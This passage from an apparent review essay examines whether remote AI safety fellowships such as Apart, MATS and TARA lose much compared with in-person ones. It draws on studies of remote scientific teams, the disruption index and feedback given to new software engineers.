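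The programs also recruit from one another. A physicist who took part in EleutherAI's summer program became a MATS fellow immediately afterwards, and thought he got in because of the summer. Apart also lists alumni who went on to MATS. If one of them later gets a safety job, both programs can count it as a success. A remote program that people use to find out whether they like research may be working well even if most of its alumni's later successes appear in another program's statistics.

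### Mixed formats, and a fairer test

Some programs bring participants together locally while the expert works remotely. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) ran this way for 14 weeks in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. Participants met in their own city every Saturday from 9:30 to 17:00 and worked in pairs, with remote help from a teaching assistant. They usually studied for about another three and a half hours a week, for a total of roughly 150 hours. TARA was mainly a technical course, with a project in the last three weeks, so its papers cannot be compared with Apart's.

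TARA's completion rate can be loosely compared with that of EleutherAI's summer program. TARA admitted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 of them (90%) finished, while 70% of EleutherAI's participants were still active at the end of the summer. TARA's participants guessed they would have had a 42% chance of completing the material alone. Meeting with others each week probably helped, but each participant also paid a bond of A$150, which TARA returned with an extra A$15 on completion. By the time of TARA's report, one participant had a place in a research program and three had part-time AI safety roles.

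TARA cost A$899 per participant, with free venues and volunteer organisers. The organisers estimate that the mixed model keeps at least 70% of the quality of a residential course, but they did not run one to compare it with. Apart's hackathons also have local sites. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, an organiser's account, puts that hub's cost at $104 per participant. Apart estimates that an online place costs at most about $42. The organiser found that volunteer time, not money, limited the hub.

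In a fairer test, a program would admit people through one process and then assign some to an office and others to remote work, ideally at random. No AI safety program appears to have published such a comparison. AI Safety Camp has run in both formats, but years apart and with different kinds of applicants, so its evaluator focused on the online camps.

MATS has come closest to comparing remote and in-person output. Its 2024 extension had 36 participants in London, Berkeley and remote locations, all of whom had already been through the main program. MATS reported that 75% of them published a paper, a forum post or code, but this figure combines the three groups. Its summer 2026 program also allowed remote work, depending on the mentor's preference. Splitting the results by location would be informative, although remote fellows would still differ from the others in who mentored them.

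## What studies of remote teams outside AI safety show

Researchers outside AI safety have compared remote and in-person work on a larger scale than any AI safety program could. In these studies, distant co-authors were slightly less likely to write groundbreaking papers, though this may have stopped being true after 2010. Newcomers also got less feedback when they sat apart from their teammates. Nearly all the people studied were established scientists or paid staff, so the results apply only partly to volunteers who work on a project ten hours a week.

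### How often remote teams write disruptive papers

In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analysed 20 million journal articles that teams published between 1960 and 2020. They called a team onsite if all its authors worked in the same city, and remote otherwise. They compared how often each kind of team produced disruptive work, meaning work that opens a new line of research instead of extending an old one. *Nature* published the study in November 2023 with the same main figures.

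Their disruption score depends on what later papers cite. Later authors who cite a paper without the earlier work in its reference list are treating it as a new starting point. Those who cite it alongside that earlier work are treating it as one more step on an existing path. The formula is

D = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. Scores run from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 20 cite it with one of its references, and 120 cite only the references. The score is (60 − 20) / 200, or 0.2. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while a famous 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017. Lin and colleagues counted every paper with a score above zero as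 disruptive.

By this measure, 28% of papers from teams in one city were disruptive, compared with 24% from remote teams within one time zone and 22% from teams that spanned time zones. So about two-thirds of the drop appears before anyone has to schedule a call across time zones. But these are raw figures, and remote teams differ from onsite teams in other ways. For example, they have grown larger, and larger teams score lower. The gap between onsite and remote teams shrinks as Lin and colleagues account for more of these differences:

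| Differences accounted for | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| Team size | 3.8 |
| Also whether the paper appeared after 2000 | 2.6 |
| Also the field | 2.6 |
| Also who the authors are | 1.5 |
| Also career age, mix of disciplines and strength of ties | 0.9 |

After controlling for everything in the table, the predicted share of disruptive papers falls from 20.4% for teams in one city to 19.5% for teams more than 600 km apart. A program with 22 papers, Apart's total in late 2025, would produce about 0.2 fewer disruptive papers by working remotely. The time-zone comparison doesn't include these controls. If they reduced the extra drop across time zones by the same proportion, only about 0.4 percentage points would remain.

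The sample also differs from AI safety fellowships. Lin and colleagues left out conference papers, which make up much of what AI safety fellows publish. A professor with a distant co-author usually still has colleagues nearby, whereas a fellow who does research in the evenings after an unrelated job may have nobody nearby to discuss it with. The penalty for fellows could therefore be larger than 0.9 points. However, few people expect a first paper written in 240 hours to start a new line of research, so a slightly lower chance of doing so is a small loss.

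### Whether the score measures disruption

Researchers disagree about what the disruption score measures. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, reviewed the literature, found several biases and called for more work on the score's validity before anyone uses it to evaluate research. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that even a perfect score of 1 could reflect only a change in what people cite, such as later authors citing a convenient recent article instead of the older work behind it. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) interprets a high score more narrowly, as meaning that a paper has displaced the best-known work it cites.

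The most important objection for remote teams is that a longer reference list can lower a paper's score. In the example above, 60 later papers cite the paper alone and 20 cite it together with one of its references. Suppose the paper's reference list had also included a popular article that 25 of those 60 cite. Those 25 would then count as citing both, so the balance would change from 60 against 20 to 35 against 45, and the score would become negative even though the research is the same.

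Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found that the average disruption score falls steeply as reference lists grow and turns negative at about 11 references. Larger teams cite more references, which makes their papers look less disruptive. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists matched those of single authors, the well-known advantage of small teams reversed. They then scored each paper against one reference at a time and averaged the results. This measure was better at identifying Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs, and it also gave larger teams higher scores.

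Huang and Xie tested team size, not distance. But remote teams are larger on average, so they may well have longer reference lists too. Lin and colleagues did not control for list length, and the 0.9-point gap is small enough that longer lists could explain all of it, or even hide an advantage for remote teams.

One result from Lin and colleagues avoids the problem because it doesn't use citations. They found that 0.40% of onsite papers introduced a new scientific concept, compared with 0.32% of remote papers. This somewhat supports their conclusion, although the comparison doesn't account for differences in field, period or team size.

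### Whether the penalty has disappeared

*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) found a more hopeful result for remote teams. Carl Benedikt Frey also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. The 2022 study better isolates the effect of distance because it followed teams with exactly the same members before and after they split between institutions. It counted a team as disruptive in a given year if the team's average score was in the top 10%.

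Over the whole period from 1961 to 2020, a split made a team 0.6 percentage points less likely to be disruptive, against an average of about 10%. The effect was negative in every period up to 2010, slightly positive but not statistically significant in the 2010s, and positive and significant after 2015. Chen and colleagues think the likely reason is better tools, such as Google Drive, Slack, Zoom and Overleaf, which all spread after 2010. They also found that splits did less harm in countries with more broadband connections, though that result was only weakly significant.

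The *Nature* paper's results are partly consistent with this. After controls, the penalty for remote teams was about 1.3 points up to 2000 and 0.8 points afterwards. Lin and colleagues did not analyze the 2010s separately, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the reversal. The reversal calls for some caution because the data end in 2020, so papers from after 2015 had only a few years to collect the citations that determine their scores. Chen and colleagues also used the original disruption score, which is sensitive to reference lists.

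In *Disrupting science*, a VoxEU summary of their study, the researchers warn against concluding that face-to-face contact no longer matters. After 2010, a team benefited when a member moved to a higher-ranked university, probably because that member could bring back ideas from new colleagues. The title of the University of Oxford's press release, *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, is much less cautious.

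AI safety fellows use the same tools, so the improvement since 2010 should help them too. But the teams in this study had already published together at one institution, so they knew each other's habits and strengths before they had to rely on video calls. Members of an Apart team may have met at an online hackathon a few weeks earlier. Most fellows also don't have a university department to bring ideas back from.

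Studies of distance and citations have had mixed results. Lin and colleagues found that papers whose authors were farther apart received more citations in their first five years. Chen and colleagues found that the same team received 6% fewer citations after it split. Both findings can be true if prominent scientists, whose papers attract citations anyway, have more distant co-authors.

Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, studied 1.6 million preprints and found that after 2020 co-authors worked farther apart and first-year citations declined. They suspect that the loss of spontaneous meetings lowered research quality. The evidence for this is weak because many other things changed in 2020, and their own comparison of teams suggests that citations peak at certain distances rather than falling steadily with distance.

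### Who comes up with the idea

For junior researchers, the most relevant result in the *Nature* paper is that scientists were less likely to help conceive the research when they worked remotely. Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 author statements of who did what on papers in four journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. The same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of their onsite papers but only 51% of their remote ones. Their chance of performing experiments hardly changed, at 42% onsite and 43% remote.

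Lin and colleagues then looked at pairs of co-authors. In onsite teams, the chance that two authors conceived the research together was about 34%, however much their citation counts differed. In remote teams, it was 33% for two authors with equal citations and fell by about two percentage points for every tenfold difference, to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many as the other. At that rate, a fellow with 5 citations and a remote advisor with 5,000 would have a chance of roughly 26%.

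Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that remote teams give newcomers technical tasks and exclude them from developing ideas. At least part of it could have a less worrying explanation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that many unequal pairs in one city are students and their own supervisors, who are supposed to develop ideas together. A little-cited author in another city is more likely to be somebody else's student, who joined to run one experiment. When Lin and colleagues compared the same pairs working onsite and remotely, and controlled for field, period and team size, the drop was only about two points.

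In AI safety programs, how a project begins probably matters more than distance. Apart fellows come up with their research idea at a hackathon, before an advisor gets involved. SPAR mentors propose the projects, and would presumably do so even if everyone worked in one building. The result is still a reasonable warning for later in a project, when somebody has to decide what to try after the first experiment fails. An advisor who has one call a week with a novice may find it quicker to assign the next task than to work out with them what it should be.

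### Feedback for new engineers

The most detailed study of newcomers, *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), followed software engineers at a large online retailer from 2019 to 2024. On average, the engineers were 29 years old and had worked there for only 1.4 years. Colleagues had to review any important code change before it went live, and they left written comments, much as a supervisor does on a draft.

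Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home, so no team sat together. Emanuel and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of sitting together from how much the one-building teams' advantage shrank.

While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their teammates received 1.92 more comments on each change than engineers on split teams. After the offices closed, that advantage shrank by 1.47 comments, which implies that sitting near teammates raises feedback by 18.3%. A disproportionate share of the lost comments were helpful ones. New hires and young engineers lost the most, and women were more affected than men, partly because they asked fewer colleagues for feedback when they couldn't ask in person.

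The engineers' work improved too. After the company told staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teammates shared their office became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce serious bugs than engineers on scattered teams, a big improvement given that only 3.5% of all changes contain such bugs. Newer and younger engineers gained about twice as much as the average. Some of this gain came from senior engineers, who wrote less code when they sat near their colleagues.

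This study probably applies to AI safety fellows better than the studies of co-authors do, because it looks at the written feedback people get while they are still learning. Engineers also asked more follow-up questions when they sat near their teammates. A fellow who has to wait a day for each answer is presumably even more tempted not to ask. But the retailer's reviewers had no explicit incentive to comment at length, while Apart pays project managers to comment on drafts and code, which may make up for some of the lost feedback. Engineers on split teams also still got most of the feedback. A fellow who works ten hours a week instead of forty probably loses far more learning to the shorter hours than to the distance.

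Emanuel and colleagues found that having a teammate a ten-minute walk away reduced feedback about as much as having one several states away, because most teams held their daily meeting by video if even one person could not be in the room. When a new hire in another location joined a team that had sat together, feedback fell sharply even between the original members, who still shared an office. A new hire in the same office caused no such drop.

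In programs with local hubs, if two fellows work from the same hub and their teammate lives abroad, the two may gain less than they expect from sharing a room, because the team will still meet online. They might avoid this by reviewing each other's work in person between calls. TARA's participants did not have this problem because they worked in pairs with people in their own city.

### An experiment with remote interns

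None of these studies assigned people at random, but *Virtual water coolers* (Choudhury, Lane and Bojinov, 2023) did. However, it compared different kinds of online contact and had no office group. According to a World Bank blog post, the study took place at a large global organisation where everyone worked remotely in summer 2020, and which wanted its interns to have a good experience without visiting the office. Business Insider reported that the cohort had 1,370 interns.

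The researchers tested several types of contact, including "virtual water coolers", which were informal video sessions for a small group of interns and a senior manager. They concluded that these sessions may improve performance. Business Insider reported that interns who had such conversations with managers were significantly more likely to get a full-time job at the end.

Like many fellows, these interns were newcomers who had never met their colleagues in person, and any program could easily arrange an occasional group call. But the interns were also competing for jobs at the organisation where the senior managers worked. A manager may remember an intern they have chatted with when the offers go out, even if that intern's work is no better. An AI safety advisor usually has no job to offer, though a recommendation from one could help a fellow in a similar way.

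These sessions seem to have gone better than the coffee chats at the Finnish bootcamp, which soon fizzled out, and this may also be because someone senior was there. People tired from hours on a screen need a reason to join another call, and a chance to talk to someone who knows the field or might hire them is a good one.
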